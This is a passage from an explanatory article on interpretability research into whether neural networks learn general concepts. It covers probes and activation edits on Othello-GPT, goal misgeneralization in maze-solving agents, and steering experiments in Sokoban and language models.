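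The network lost track of its location mainly in situations that were rare in training. Its training routes began 9 moves from the destination, while the pairs of intersections used to draw the map were a median of 32 moves apart. On long routes, the network's internal signal for its current intersection could weaken until the signal for another intersection was stronger. When Beckmann and colleagues strengthened the correct signal throughout each route, the share of routes without an illegal move rose from 91.5% to 97.3%. Their account also suggests why the comparison with random errors was misleading, since a network that represents the wrong intersection makes different errors from one that represents the correct intersection but occasionally outputs a wrong turn.

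They also found that intersections with the same legal turns tend to have similar activations. If the network confuses two of these intersections, its next turn will probably still be legal, so a high rate of legal turns can hide a failure to track its location. Vafa and colleagues illustrate the same weakness with a version of Connect Four that has 1,000 rows, in which players keep dropping discs until the board is full. A program that ignores the board and picks one of the seven columns at random makes legal moves over 99% of the time, because the columns are almost never full.

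### Why chess and Manhattan came out differently

The two studies differ in both task and scoring. The chess network receives the whole board before every move, while the Manhattan network must work out its position from the list of turns. The table above scores chess moves individually, but a single illegal turn makes an entire route count as a failure. If the chess network's 96.45% legality on Chess960 starting positions applied independently to 38 moves in a row, only about 25% of such runs would be free of errors.

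Training data made at least as much difference. Random walks cover much more of what can happen in a city than shortest routes, which are a small and very orderly subset. Vafa and colleagues found the same contrast in Othello. When they forced detours in the games, the Othello-GPT trained on random games still played almost perfectly, but the one trained on championship games failed immediately. This is a reason to begin a test of corners with the network trained on random games.

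Manhattan's street map also has few general patterns to learn. The navigation network had to learn thousands of streets largely one by one, because knowing the streets at one intersection doesn't reveal those at another. In chess and Othello, the same rules apply all over the board. A navigation network may make mistakes because its map is incomplete or because it has lost track of its position, but neither would show that networks cannot form a general concept when the data contain one.

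### Cheese in the corner

Sometimes training data fit two concepts equally well, and only an unfamiliar situation can show which one a network learned. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) reports an early demonstration using reinforcement learning, in which a network learns by trial and error from rewards. The network controlled a mouse in randomly generated mazes and received a reward for reaching a piece of cheese, which was always in the upper right corner. Going to the cheese and going to the corner therefore earned the same reward. When the researchers put the cheese elsewhere, the mouse ignored it and went to the corner.

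More varied training made the networks rely less on location. Langosco and colleagues trained networks with the cheese at random places in a region around the corner. The larger the region, the better the networks did when the cheese could be anywhere, though they continued to rely on location until the region was quite large. In CoinRun, a game where the coin normally lies at the right-hand end of the level, placing it at random in 2% of training levels greatly reduced this reliance. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, found that spreading the coins over the last 20% of the level was enough for the trained player to find them anywhere. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) rebuilt the maze with an adjustable chance that the cheese would be placed at random, so experimenters can control how often reaching the cheese and reaching the corner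 are separate goals in training.

A failure to go to the cheese does not show what the network learned instead. In CoinRun, the player might have learned to go to the wall at the end of the level or to go right. Langosco and colleagues made the wall permeable, and the player ran through it in all 114 trials in which it got there, so "go right" was the better description. Similarly, the mouse could reach the upper right corner by preferring to go up and to the right, and the cheese was never in the other three corners during training. The mouse's behaviour is therefore not evidence of a concept that covers all four corners.

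The two goals can also coexist in one network. In *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) studied a network from the same project that was trained with the cheese somewhere in the upper-right five-by-five area. They tested it on 5,239 mazes in which the paths to the cheese and the corner split, and it reached the cheese in 71.4% of them. Three measures of distance predicted its choice with 82.4% accuracy. The mouse was more likely to go to cheese that was closer in a straight line, even when walking distance was accounted for. The researchers also found 11 channels (grids of activations) that tracked the cheese's position, so the network had learned to represent the cheese even though it did not always go there.

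Langosco and colleagues ran another version that removed location as a clue. They trained a network to reach a randomly placed yellow line, then made it choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It went to the gem in 89% of 102 trials, so it had mostly learned colour rather than shape. *Colour versus Shape Goal Misgeneralization in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) followed this up in five-by-five mazes without dead ends. It plotted most of its results as preferences against abilities, because this kind of failure depends on how the two interact.

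### Adding new places to a learned map

An experimenter can also add something new to a network's environment and test how much of what the network has already learned applies to the addition. This requires further training, called fine-tuning, because the network first has to learn something about the addition.

*Convergent World Representations and Divergent Tasks* (Park, 2026) trained a transformer on seven geometric tasks about 5,075 real cities, such as giving the distance between two cities or the angle formed by three. The training data contained only arbitrary city numbers and the answers, not coordinates. After the network was trained on all seven tasks, its activations for the cities formed a recognisable world map.

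Park then invented 100 cities in the Atlantic Ocean, called them Atlantis, and fine-tuned the network on 100,000 examples that used them in a single task. The fine-tuning data also included some of the original data, to keep the network from forgetting it, and a small set of examples from several tasks. If the network used one map for every task, learning the new cities' locations through one task should have helped with the other six.

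Fine-tuning on angles improved performance with the new cities on all the tasks, while fine-tuning on distances helped only with distances. Park next fine-tuned the network on every pair of tasks. Pairs that included distance tended to do worse than the better of their two tasks alone, though it would be reasonable to expect them to do as well.

The activations differed in the same way. Park trained a probe to read coordinates from the activations for 4,000 original cities, then applied it to the new cities in Atlantis. The probe placed them fairly well after fine-tuning on angles and compass directions, but failed completely after fine-tuning on distances and perimeters. Across all the pairs, errors were nearly ten times as large when the pair included distance. A network that had Atlantis in its data from the start placed those cities as accurately as the others, so the location in the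 middle of an ocean did not cause the errors.

Park suggests that training on distances led the networks to store the new cities in a part of their activations that the other tasks did not use. The evidence is correlational and comes from small networks, and the cause remains unknown. But it shows that a network can have a good shared map and still fail to add new places to it.

The same method would make Mitchell's ten-by-ten Othello board a fairer test. An experimenter could give Othello-GPT tokens for the 36 extra squares, fine-tune it on some of their flanking patterns, and test it on others. Success on the untrained patterns would be good evidence of a shared rule. Failure would be harder to interpret, because fine-tuning might have stored the new squares where the network's existing rule could not use them.

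## Reading a concept out of the network's activations

A network that has learned one flanking rule can make the same moves as one that has learned hundreds of local rules, so researchers also look inside the network, usually with a probe. Researchers probed Othello-GPT as follows.

1. Run the trained network on many games and record its activations at one layer after each move. This gives a list of 512 numbers, written *x*.
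2. Replay each game with an ordinary Othello program to find out what is on the square of interest: nothing, a black disc or a white disc.
3. Train the probe to predict this label from *x*, without changing the network's own parameters.
4. Measure the probe's error rate on examples kept out of its training.
5. Repeat the procedure on a copy of the network with random, untrained parameters.

The simplest probe is linear. It computes

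*p* = softmax(*Wx*),

where *W* is a table of weights with three rows, one for each label. Each row multiplies the 512 activations by its weights and adds up the results to give a score, and the softmax function turns the three scores into probabilities. A two-layer probe computes

*p* = softmax(*W*₁ ReLU(*W*₂*x*)).

Here *W*₂ produces intermediate numbers, ReLU replaces the negative ones with zero, and *W*₁ combines the results into three scores. Unlike a linear probe, which can only add up evidence from individual activations, a two-layer probe can also respond to combinations of activations.

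Li and colleagues trained both kinds. The table gives the lowest error rate at any layer.

| Probe | Untrained network | Trained on championship games | Trained on random games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 26.7% | 23.6% | 20.4% |
| Two-layer | 25.4% | 9.4% | 1.7% |

The 1.7% came from the seventh layer, where the same kind of probe had an error rate of 26.2% on the untrained network.

Probes can read about three quarters of the board from an untrained network because its activations still carry the list of moves, which reveals where the discs are. Over the 59 positions of a full game, the board holds 34 discs on average, so about 53% of squares are filled. (Li and colleagues put the error rate of always answering "empty" at 52.95% in one place and 47% in another, and this count supports the first.) A probe that identified every filled square but picked colours at random would be wrong on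 half of them, or about 26.5% of all squares. The error rate for the untrained network is almost exactly that, so the probes could get almost nothing about colour from its activations. By the same measure, the linear probes on the trained network did only slightly better than picking colours at random.

### "Mine" and "yours"

Li and colleagues concluded that if the network represented the board, it did not do so in a simple linear form. In 2023, Neel Nanda, Andrew Lee and Martin Wattenberg labelled each disc by whether it belonged to the player about to move or to the opponent, instead of by whether it was black or white. Linear probes then worked. Lee and colleagues, using these labels, report 99% accuracy, and Cao and colleagues report 99.4% at the layer they studied.

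Algebra shows why the labels mattered so much. Let *m* be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let *t* be 1 if Black is about to move and −1 if White is. The disc is black when *m* and *t* are equal. Suppose the activations contain both numbers, and a linear probe computes the score *am* + *bt* + *c*, which should be positive for black discs and negative for white ones. The two cases with a black disc have scores of *a* + *b* + *c* and −*a* − *b* + *c*, which add up to 2*c*. The scores for the two cases with a white disc also add up to 2*c*. The first total would have to be positive and the second negative, but they are equal, so no linear probe of this form can succeed.

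This is the XOR problem again, and a two-layer probe can solve it. ReLU(*m* + *t*) + ReLU(−*m* − *t*) equals 2 for a black disc and 0 for a white one, so two intermediate numbers are enough for each square. The two-layer probes probably succeeded by computing the disc's color themselves.

Labelling discs as one's own or the opponent's also suits the task. The flanking rule is then the same for both players, so the network can use the same computation for Black and White. This is a small abstraction across the two colours, but not across squares.

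A more powerful probe could compute more of the answer itself, and a powerful enough one could replay the whole game, because the activations retain much of the move list. But the same kind of probe failed on the untrained network, so the 1.7% error rate must depend mostly on what the network learned in training. This check applies only to probes of that size with that amount of training. A simple probe is less able to compute the answer itself, but it can fail because the experimenter chose the wrong labels, so its failure is weak evidence that a concept is absent. Even when a simple probe succeeds, an intervention is needed to show that the network uses what the probe reads.

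### Sixty-four probes and a shared format

The board probes described so far are 64 separate probes, one per square, each with three rows of weights. Each is trained only on labels for its own square, independently of the others. All 64 would succeed on a network that kept a separate, unrelated record of each square, so their success can't show that the network has a concept covering several squares.

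Lee and colleagues built a probe that has to share. A single linear map turns the activations into a table *B*, and the score for label *c* on square *s* is

**r**ₛᵀ *B* **f**꜀,

where **r**ₛ is a list of 52 numbers for the square and **f**꜀ is a pair of numbers for the label. The pair for "mine" is the same on every square. This probe had only 57.5% as many parameters as the separate probes, yet it also reached 99% accuracy. When the researchers compressed the separate probes to the same size by a standard method that ignores squares and colours, accuracy fell to 85%.

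The lists of numbers for the squares also reflected the layout of the board. For each square, about 60% of the squares with the most similar lists were its neighbours on the board. The distance between two squares in rows and columns explained 54% of the variation in how similar their lists were. Some of this match could come from the probe or from regularities in Othello positions, so Lee and colleagues also trained the probe on artificial activations that gave every combination of square and label a random code. Distance then explained 24% of the variation, so most of the match seems to come from Othello-GPT. The researchers do not claim that the network itself combines squares and colours in this way.

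Their probe trained on labels for all 64 squares, so it does not show that anything learned on some squares applies to another. They also tried a variant that could test this, which describes each square by one list of numbers for its row and another for its column. An experimenter could leave out every label for A1, let the probe learn A1's two lists from the other squares in row A and column 1, and check whether it still reads A1 correctly. Each list would need fewer than eight numbers, because with eight the probe can treat every square independently, and the part for A1 would remain untrained.

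Some researchers have tried to do without board probes. Yuan and Søgaard (2025), in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, trained seven language models on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2 and Mistral. With the full set of random games, all seven made illegal moves less than 0.1% of the time, though the error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when they had to produce two moves in a row. The researchers then looked for a linear map that would turn one model's activations into another's. Across seven pairs of models trained on random games, the similarity after mapping ranged from 72.6% to 97.2%. (The abstract says up to 99%.)

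Yuan and Søgaard regard the similarity between different models' activations as stronger evidence for a world model than probes provide. But the models they compared had trained on only 20,000 games and still made illegal moves between 24% and 38% of the time. BART and Mistral, the pair with the most similar activations, had error rates of 31.7% and 34.4%. So two models can have very similar activations before either has learned the rules well, perhaps because both have learned which squares players tend to fill early or late.

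### The search for a corner direction

Training a linear probe to separate the four corner tokens from the other 56 would not show that Othello-GPT has a concept of a corner if the probe used the network's initial token vectors. Othello-GPT starts by turning each of its 60 tokens into a vector of 512 numbers. With so few vectors in so many dimensions, a linear probe could almost certainly separate any four tokens from the rest, whether or not they were corners.

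To give each token a chosen score, the probe needs weights *w* that satisfy

**v**ᵢ · *w* = *y*ᵢ

for every token, where **v**ᵢ is the token's vector and *y*ᵢ its score. That is 60 equations with 512 unknowns. They have a solution for any choice of scores as long as no token's vector is a weighted sum of the others, and random vectors of this length practically always meet that condition. A linear probe can therefore split the tokens in any of 2⁶⁰ ways, more than a billion billion. It can find a direction for the corners in an untrained network, and it can just as easily find one for A3, D7, F2 and G6. In both cases, it has only memorised a list.

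A transfer probe avoids this problem. The experimenter trains it on three corners and some of the other squares, then tests it on the fourth corner and the remaining squares. If the network represents something that all four corners share, the probe should score the fourth corner higher than the other test squares. The experimenter repeats this, leaving out a different corner each time.

The result needs a comparison, because a probe will sometimes give the missing square a high score by luck. The experimenter can repeat the test with other sets of four squares, of which there are

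(60 × 59 × 58 × 57) / 24 = 487,635,

counting the corners. Leaving out each member in turn gives about 1.95 million small probes. That is feasible with vectors this short, although a few thousand random sets would usually be enough. The corners should transfer better than nearly all of them.

Other sets of four squares should also transfer well if the network has learned the board's symmetry. Like the corners, B2, B7, G2 and G7 form a class of equivalent squares, and so do C3, C6, F3 and F6. Another 420 sets consist of four squares from one of the six classes of eight equivalent squares. If all these sets transfer about as well as the corners, the network probably represents symmetry in general, with corners as one example.

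A network that represented only each square's row and column would not pass the test. Any linear score based on row and column numbers gives A4 a value between those of A1 and A8, so a cutoff that classifies both of those as corners must also classify A4 as one. A more serious problem is that a network might pass by representing only how late players tend to fill a square. In random games, players take all four corners equally often and at the same average point in the game, because the corners are equivalent. Some of the comparison sets should therefore consist of squares that players fill at about the same time as corners.

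### Subgroups and the identity element

Kvinge, Aguilar and colleagues (2026) used this kind of comparison with random sets in *Can Neural Networks Learn Small Algebraic Worlds?*, where they trained small networks to perform the operation of a group. A group is a set with an operation that combines any two of its elements into another element, subject to a few rules. For example, the rotations and reflections of a regular polygon form a group, in which combining two elements means doing one after the other. A subgroup is a smaller group inside a group. The rotations alone form a subgroup, because combining two rotations always gives another rotation.

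The networks received arbitrary labels for the elements and no information about subgroups. Kvinge and colleagues trained linear probes to tell whether both inputs belonged to a given subgroup, then trained the same probes on random subsets of the same size. Probes generally did substantially better on the subgroups, especially in later layers. Early layers are less informative in networks whose input has a separate slot for each element, because a probe on those layers can recognise any subset by learning which slots belong to it. The same is true of the 60 Othello tokens.

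Representing these subgroups probably helped the networks during training, because knowing whether each input is a rotation or a reflection rules out half the possible answers. But the results varied between runs. In transformers trained on the 120 ways of rearranging five objects, probes could not detect one large subgroup when training converged within 20 to 50 epochs, but could when it took more than 100. All the networks had learned the task, so one could not tell from their accuracy which of them represented the subgroup.

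Kvinge and colleagues found no sign that the networks treated the identity element as special. The identity leaves any element it is combined with unchanged, as zero does in addition. Accuracy on problems involving the identity rose in step with accuracy on all problems. This is not very surprising, because only 199 of the 10,000 problems in a group of 100 elements involve the identity, so a special rule for them would help little.

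The researchers also withheld some elements from training entirely and tested whether the networks could combine them with the identity. No network could do so reliably, but this is very weak evidence that they lacked the concept, because the labels are arbitrary and a network that has never received a label as input cannot determine which output matches it. Kvinge and colleagues leave open whether the networks lacked the concept or the tests missed it.

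### Scrambled tokens and altered rules

A concept might also carry over from one game to another. *MetaOthello* trained networks on mixtures of two games, usually including ordinary Othello, and compared the directions that linear board probes found for each game. One variant, Iago, keeps Othello's rules but scrambles the tokens. The similarity between the Iago and Othello directions was 0.03, no higher than chance. Rotating one set to match the other as closely as possible raised the similarity to 0.98.

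Part of that rise is automatic, because a rotation of 192 directions in 512 dimensions has so much freedom that it raised even shuffled directions to 0.68. In a second, more convincing test, the researchers estimated a single rotation from activations in matching games, then applied it to the network's activations in new games. At any of the first seven layers, this made the network predict the scrambled game's moves almost perfectly.

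The network had thus learned largely the same structure for both vocabularies, which is good evidence that the structure does not depend on particular tokens. But the comparison matches each square in one game with the same square in the other, so it could also succeed if the network kept 64 unrelated records, one per square. To test for structure across squares, an experimenter could fit the rotation to the directions for some squares and check whether it also aligns the rest.

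The other variants change the rules. In NoMidFlip, a move flips only the two outermost discs of a flanked line. Before rotation, the probe directions for NoMidFlip had a similarity of about 0.95 with those for ordinary Othello, and they differed most on the squares where the two rules most often disagree. DelFlank changes the game more, since players remove flanked discs and may move next to any disc of their own. The similarity of its probe directions to those for ordinary Othello was about 0.67 before rotation and, in most layers, over 0.90 after it.

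The board representation for DelFlank failed in one rare situation, when the list of moves was legal in both DelFlank and ordinary Othello. The researchers expected at most about one in 20 million random DelFlank games to remain legal in both beyond move 12. On such lists, the DelFlank probes fell to about 67% accuracy, while the probes for ordinary Othello had about 99%. The network had apparently stopped tracking the DelFlank board and tracked only the ordinary one. Testing only on typical games would have missed this failure. The researchers trained each network only once, so it is unclear how much the results depend on the random seed.

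### Chess concepts in shuffled positions

In *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess*, Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues (2025) used transfer probes to study six strategic concepts in a chess transformer with 270 million parameters. The concepts included control of the centre and the knight outpost, a knight settled deep in the opponent's territory and supported by a pawn. The researchers trained the probes on expert-labelled positions from standard chess, then tested them on 240 positions from Chess960, 40 for each concept.

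Accuracy fell for all six concepts with all three types of probe. For knight outposts, the accuracy of the best type fell from 83.6% to 72.4%. The abstract reports drops of 10–20%, but those in the results table range from 1.5 to 11.7 percentage points, and only 4 of the 18 exceed 10 points. Lomasov and colleagues conclude that the network relies on memorised patterns more than on abstract understanding.

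Another of their results makes this doubtful. They also trained probes on Chess960 positions alone. With logistic regression, a standard linear probe, these did worse on Chess960 than the probes trained on standard chess for all six concepts. If the concepts had failed to carry over, the probes trained on Chess960 should have done better. They may have had too few training examples, and the Chess960 positions may be harder, as the researchers suggest. In either case, the drop from standard chess to Chess960 doesn't measure transfer by itself. A transferred probe should be compared with one trained on the new kind of position, with the same number of examples for both.

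The researchers also found that accuracy was highest in the early layers, at up to about 85%, and fell to between 50% and 65% by layer 15 of 18. They describe the later layers as drifting away from human concepts. But early layers are close to the input, which lists every piece, so a probe there may compute the concept from the pieces. The study didn't include an untrained network, and comparing against one would help show how much the chess network's training contributed.

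The same probe has to recognise an outpost wherever the knight stands on the board. To find out whether the network has one concept for all those squares, an experimenter could train the probe on outposts on the left side of the board and test it on outposts on the right.

### One probe for illegal moves

Cao and colleagues used a single linear probe to classify moves as legal or illegal anywhere on the Othello board. They took moves from computer-generated games of random legal play, replaced some with illegal ones, and recorded Othello-GPT's activations immediately after each move. The probe's accuracy was 89.0%, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was 77.6%, against 25% for guessing, when the categories were legal moves and three kinds of violation: moves to an occupied square, moves that flank nothing, and moves that would be legal only for the opponent. Accuracy was lowest for moves to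 occupied squares, although a repeated token in the move list is enough to identify most of these moves.

This comes closer to testing for a shared concept than 64 board probes do, because the same weights have to work for A1 and F6. But a network could still pass if it had a separate direction for "illegal" on each of the 60 squares, all at right angles to one another. The sum of these directions would give a high score to an illegal move on any square, and a probe trained on all 60 could find that sum. The researchers also fitted a separate probe for each square, and on a two-dimensional map the directions for the same kind of violation grouped together. This suggests some sharing, although the map distorts finer distances.

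They also tried a method that needs no labelled examples of illegal moves. It measures how far the activations move from one turn to the next, compared with the usual distance at that point in a game. After an illegal move, the distance tended to be shorter. Given one illegal and one legal move, a score based on these distances ranked the illegal one higher about 68% of the time, or 76% when the violation was a failure to flank. The comparable figure for the trained probe was 94%, but the distance method, though crude, cannot memorise a list of squares.

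An experimenter could test whether the probe transfers to corners by training it only on moves to the other 56 squares, then testing it on legal and illegal moves to the corners. The experimenter would then repeat this with random sets of four squares left out. If the network had a separate direction for each square, the probe should do no better than chance on the squares left out. If the probe still distinguished illegal corner moves from legal ones, the network would have to represent legality in much the same way at the corners as elsewhere. This would be evidence of a shared concept of a legal move, though not of a concept specific to corners.

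## Testing whether the network uses what it encodes

A probe can detect a property that the network does not use to produce its output. Hazineh, Zhang and Chiu (2023), in *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers*, found a clear case. They trained Othello networks of several sizes. The smallest had one layer, and about 95% of its moves were legal. A linear probe could read most of the board from its activations. But when they changed the activations of a one-layer network to match a different board, its moves did not change to fit that board.

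The position of the probe probably explains much of this. In a one-layer network, the only step after the layer is scoring the 60 tokens, which just adds up weighted activations. Whether a row of discs is flanked depends on several squares together, so the scoring step could make little use of the board information encoded at that point.

### Changing one disc

Li and colleagues tested whether Othello-GPT uses its record of the board by altering that record and comparing the network's moves with those legal on the altered board.

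1. Give the network the first part of a game and read the board from its activations with a two-layer probe.
2. Choose a square and a new state for it, such as black instead of white. The altered board differs from the real one only there.
3. Adjust the activations at the latest move until the probe reports the altered board. Each adjustment is *x*′ = *x* − α ∂*L*/∂*x*, where *L* measures how far the probe's answer is from the altered board and α sets the size of the step. Training uses the same procedure to change a network's parameters, but here the parameters stay fixed and the activations change.
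4. Let the network compute its next layer, adjust the activations again, and continue to the last layer.
5. Take the *N* moves that the network rates most probable, where *N* is the number of legal moves on the altered board. Count the illegal moves among them and the legal moves missing from them.

The repetition in step 4 is necessary because each layer also draws on activations from earlier moves, which still reflect the original board. After a single adjustment, the next layer tended to restore the original disc. Li and colleagues got the best results by starting at the fourth layer. Starting earlier disturbed layers that did not yet encode the board reliably, and starting near the end left too little computation for the change to take effect.

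The researchers tested 1,000 altered boards that a legal game could reach and 1,000 that no legal game could. Without the intervention, the network's moves had an average of 2.68 errors on the reachable boards and 2.59 on the unreachable ones. The intervention reduced these averages to 0.12 and 0.06. Every illegal move in the top *N* takes the place of a legal one, so each mistake counts as two errors. This means that, with the intervention, the network made no mistakes on at least 94% of the reachable boards and 97% of the unreachable ones.

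The unreachable boards make this a strong result. No legal sequence of moves leads to them, so the network could not have memorized which moves to play there. The moves it predicted fitted the altered record, even though that record contradicted the moves it was given.

The interventions also showed that one flanking line is enough for the network to predict a move. Changing a disc on a move's only flanking line could make the network stop predicting that move, but breaking one of two lines did not.

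### Simpler edits

Adjusting 512 numbers freely might produce odd activations that happen to satisfy both the probe and the network. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, used a method with much less freedom. They simply took the direction for the desired state from their linear probe and added it to the activations at every layer:

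*x*′ = *x* + α*p*,

where *p* is the direction and α the strength of the edit. Changing a disc's owner this way reduced the average number of errors from 2.72 to 0.10. Erasing a disc reduced it from 2.73 to 0.02, compared with 0.11 for the older method. Since one fixed direction for each square and state is enough, the network probably reads the board along much the same directions as the probe.

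The network may also use something other than the board. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct set of moves often appears in an earlier layer than the complete board. They suggest that simpler rules may suffice late in the game, when more of the empty squares are legal moves. But edits to the board still worked in 1,000 late positions, with an average of 0.112 errors. Hazineh and colleagues found their edits worked mainly in the middle layers and early in the game. They altered only one layer at a time, which may be why they had less success later in the game.

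Baldwin, in *Exploring the Limits of OthelloGPT’s Emergent Representations*, went further and replaced the network's representation of the whole board. He inverted a linear probe to calculate the activations that a chosen board should produce, then overwrote the network's activations with them after one of its layers. In about 28,000 tests, this worked best after the fourth and fifth layers, where the network's moves largely fitted the new board, although his probes were most accurate at the sixth. Overwriting destroys anything else the activations contained, so the later layers must get most of what they need from the board representation.

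One of Baldwin's edits changed the disc at A1, a corner, from white to black, which should not have affected the legal moves in that position. But the probe's directions for A1 and B2 overlapped, so the edit also changed B2, and the network wrongly gave B4 a low probability. Baldwin could not tell whether the network itself stores the two squares in overlapping directions or the probe had picked up a correlation between neighbouring discs. Either way, anyone who edits a corner needs to check that the edit hasn't changed other squares.

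He also trained a network on games in which the players chose the legal move nearest to one of the four corners, which varied by game, 80% of the time and a random move otherwise. A probe could identify the favoured corner with 99% accuracy, but adding the probe's directions to the activations to switch corners had little effect. At best, the network's top choice moved towards the new corner and its previous top choice dropped only to second place. Stronger edits made the network rate all moves about equally, legal or not.

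The 99% is less impressive than it looks, because a probe on a network trained only on unbiased games reached 93%. Discs accumulate near the favoured corner, so the corner can often be predicted from the board alone. The edits also disturbed the network's record of the board, so Baldwin had not isolated the preference from the position of the discs.

### What a successful edit leaves open

The edits are good evidence that Othello-GPT uses its board record to predict moves, but they don't show that it applies one flanking rule to every square. If an edit turns B1 into an opposing disc and C1 already holds one of the player's own, A1 becomes legal under both a general rule and a local rule for that pattern.

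Unreachable boards don't separate the two explanations either, because the individual lines on those boards may have appeared many times in training. An edit could separate the explanations only if it created a pattern that the experimenter had withheld from training at that corner.

### Unit tests for concepts

*Unit Testing for Concepts in Neural Networks* (Lovering and Pavlick, 2022) treated causal use as one of several requirements for concepts. Lovering and Pavlick started from five conditions set by the philosopher Jerry Fodor. Concepts must act as causes and effects in the mind, apply to things in the world, and serve as parts of thoughts and of other concepts. Many must be learned, and different people must be able to share the same one. Lovering and Pavlick turned these conditions into four tests, leaving out learning because few doubt that networks learn.

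Their images belonged to 18 classes with invented names such as "dax". Each class combined one of three layouts (horizontal, vertical or ring), one of three shapes (rectangle, oval or polygon), and a clean or fuzzy outline. They trained linear classifiers on activations from five image networks, using some classifiers to identify the class and others to detect its components.

| Test | Requirement | Result |
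|---|---|---|
| Grounded | The class name changes correctly when one component of the image changes | Passed, with about 98% accuracy |
| Same type across contexts | A probe for a component works on classes it was not trained on | Broadly passed |
| Modular | Removing one component leaves the others readable | Largely passed |
| Causal | Removing one component makes the classifier guess about that component only | Failed by all five networks |

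The second test uses transfer probes on new combinations instead of new squares. For example, a probe might learn to recognise "vertical" from ovals and then be tested on rectangles. Accuracy was around 75% when the probe was trained on each component in only one class, and higher when it was trained on more classes.

For the last two tests, the researchers found the direction that best separated the values of a component, such as layout, and removed all variation along it. Probes could then no longer detect the layout reliably, but they could usually still detect the shape and outline. The classifier that named the classes should have had to guess the layout, giving an accuracy of 33%, but its accuracy stayed far above that in every network.

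Lovering and Pavlick suggest that a network may store "dax" as a separate unit alongside its components, and that the classifier uses only that unit. They also accept that the removal method may have caused the failure. It removed only one direction, and removing more damaged all the components. The class names came from a classifier that the researchers had trained on the finished activations. The failure therefore shows that two classifiers relied on different parts of those activations, which is weaker evidence about the network's own computation than the Othello edits.

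Results from earlier layers were mixed. The components became readable before the classes did, as expected if the network builds classes out of components. But in most of the networks, the component probes and the class classifier made different mistakes on individual images until the final layer.

### Positions that require a concept

Also in 2022, Lovering, Forde and colleagues paired probes with positions that a player can win only by using the concept being tested (*Evaluation Beyond Task Performance*). They studied AlphaZero, a program that combines a neural network with a search through possible future moves, playing Hex on a nine-by-nine board. In Hex, two players take turns filling cells, and each tries to connect two opposite edges with an unbroken chain. A basic pattern is the bridge, in which a player can connect two pieces by filling either of two empty cells. If the opponent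 fills one of these cells, the player can fill the other.

The researchers trained probes to detect nine such patterns. For comparison, they trained the same probes on boards whose cells were all scrambled in the same way, which kept the information but destroyed the patterns. They then built 100 test positions for each pattern. In the bridge test, for instance, the opponent fills one of the two cells, and AlphaZero loses unless it fills the other.

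By the end of training, AlphaZero passed the tests for all the patterns that help to connect pieces. It did worse with dead cells, where a piece of either colour cannot affect the result, and wasted moves on them in about a quarter of the tests. This may reflect how it was trained more than which concepts it learned. A wasted move doesn't change the result of a game that is already won, so training did little to discourage it.

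Performance in the test positions began to improve before the probes' accuracy did. The search seems to have found the winning replies before the network learned to represent the patterns. Someone who looked only at the moves might therefore have credited the network with a concept it did not yet have. But Lovering and colleagues did not alter any activations, and they acknowledge that they did not show that AlphaZero misplays a pattern because it fails to recognise it.

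### Redirecting a plan in Sokoban

*Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a network that plays Sokoban uses what it encodes. The player must push four boxes onto four targets on an eight-by-eight grid, and a bad push can make the puzzle impossible to solve. The network's activations form a matching grid, with 32 numbers for each square in each of three layers.

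The researchers probed for two concepts at every square, the direction from which the player would next step onto it and the direction in which the player would next push a box off it. Either label could also be "never". The labels depend on what the player does later, so a successful probe predicts the player's future behaviour. Each probe had only 160 parameters and applied them to every square, which suits this network because it also applies the same weights at every square.

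The probes did much better than similar probes given the board itself. When Bush and colleagues drew the predictions as arrows, the arrows usually formed connected routes from boxes to targets, though often with a missing arrow or another flaw. The routes grew both forwards from the boxes and backwards from the targets, and the network sometimes replaced a route that turned out to be blocked. When the researchers kept the player still for five steps, the predictions became more accurate, as if the network had used the time to improve its plan.

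For the interventions, the researchers built levels with a short route, which the player normally chose, and a longer one. They added the probe's "never" vector to squares on the short route and a direction vector at the start of the longer one, then counted how often the player solved the level by the longer route. The routes were for the player in half the levels and for a box in the other half. The table compares the probe's vectors with random vectors of similar size.

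| Layer | Player's route, probe vectors | Player's route, random vectors | Box's route, probe vectors | Box's route, random vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 94.6% | 33.7% | 56.2% | 31.5% |
| 2 | 90.1% | 29.8% | 72.7% | 30.9% |
| 3 | 98.8% | 27.8% | 80.6% | 4.1% |

Random vectors redirected the player surprisingly often, though how often varied widely from one set to another. Perhaps many kinds of disturbance on the short route can make the player avoid it. The third-layer box results are more convincing, because random vectors almost never worked there.

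Each type had 200 levels, made by rotating and reflecting 25 designs into eight versions each. A 98.8% success rate means that only two or three of the 200 levels failed on average, so the edits must have worked in every orientation. A test of corners needs similar evidence, since an edit that works at one corner should have a counterpart at each of the other three.

### Concepts that lie on a curve

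Adding a vector moves the activations in a straight line, which can cause problems when the network represents a concept along a curve. *The World Inside Neural Networks*, a 2026 post by the AI research company Goodfire, gives the example of a network trained to predict the next frame of a simulation in which a car drives through a valley. The activations for different positions of the car form a curve. When the researchers moved the activations along this curve, the car moved smoothly over the hills in the predicted frames. When they moved them in a straight line between two points on the curve, some frames were garbled. In others, the car jumped to a distant place because the line crossed another part of the curve.

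Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, compared the two methods in a language model, Llama 3.1 8B. They asked it questions such as which day comes four days after Monday, and averaged the activations for all questions with the same answer. The averages for the seven days formed a loop in calendar order. A straight edit from one average, *h*₀, to another, *h*₁, passes through the points

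(1 − *t*)*h*₀ + *th*₁,

as *t* goes from 0 to 1. For a curved edit, the researchers fitted a smooth curve *s* through the averages. If *u*₀ and *u*₁ are the positions of the two days along the curve, the edit passes through

*s*((1 − *t*)*u*₀ + *tu*₁).

Between Monday and Thursday, the curved edit made Tuesday and then Wednesday the most likely answer. Straight edits tended to jump between non-consecutive days and sometimes made unrelated words more likely than any day.

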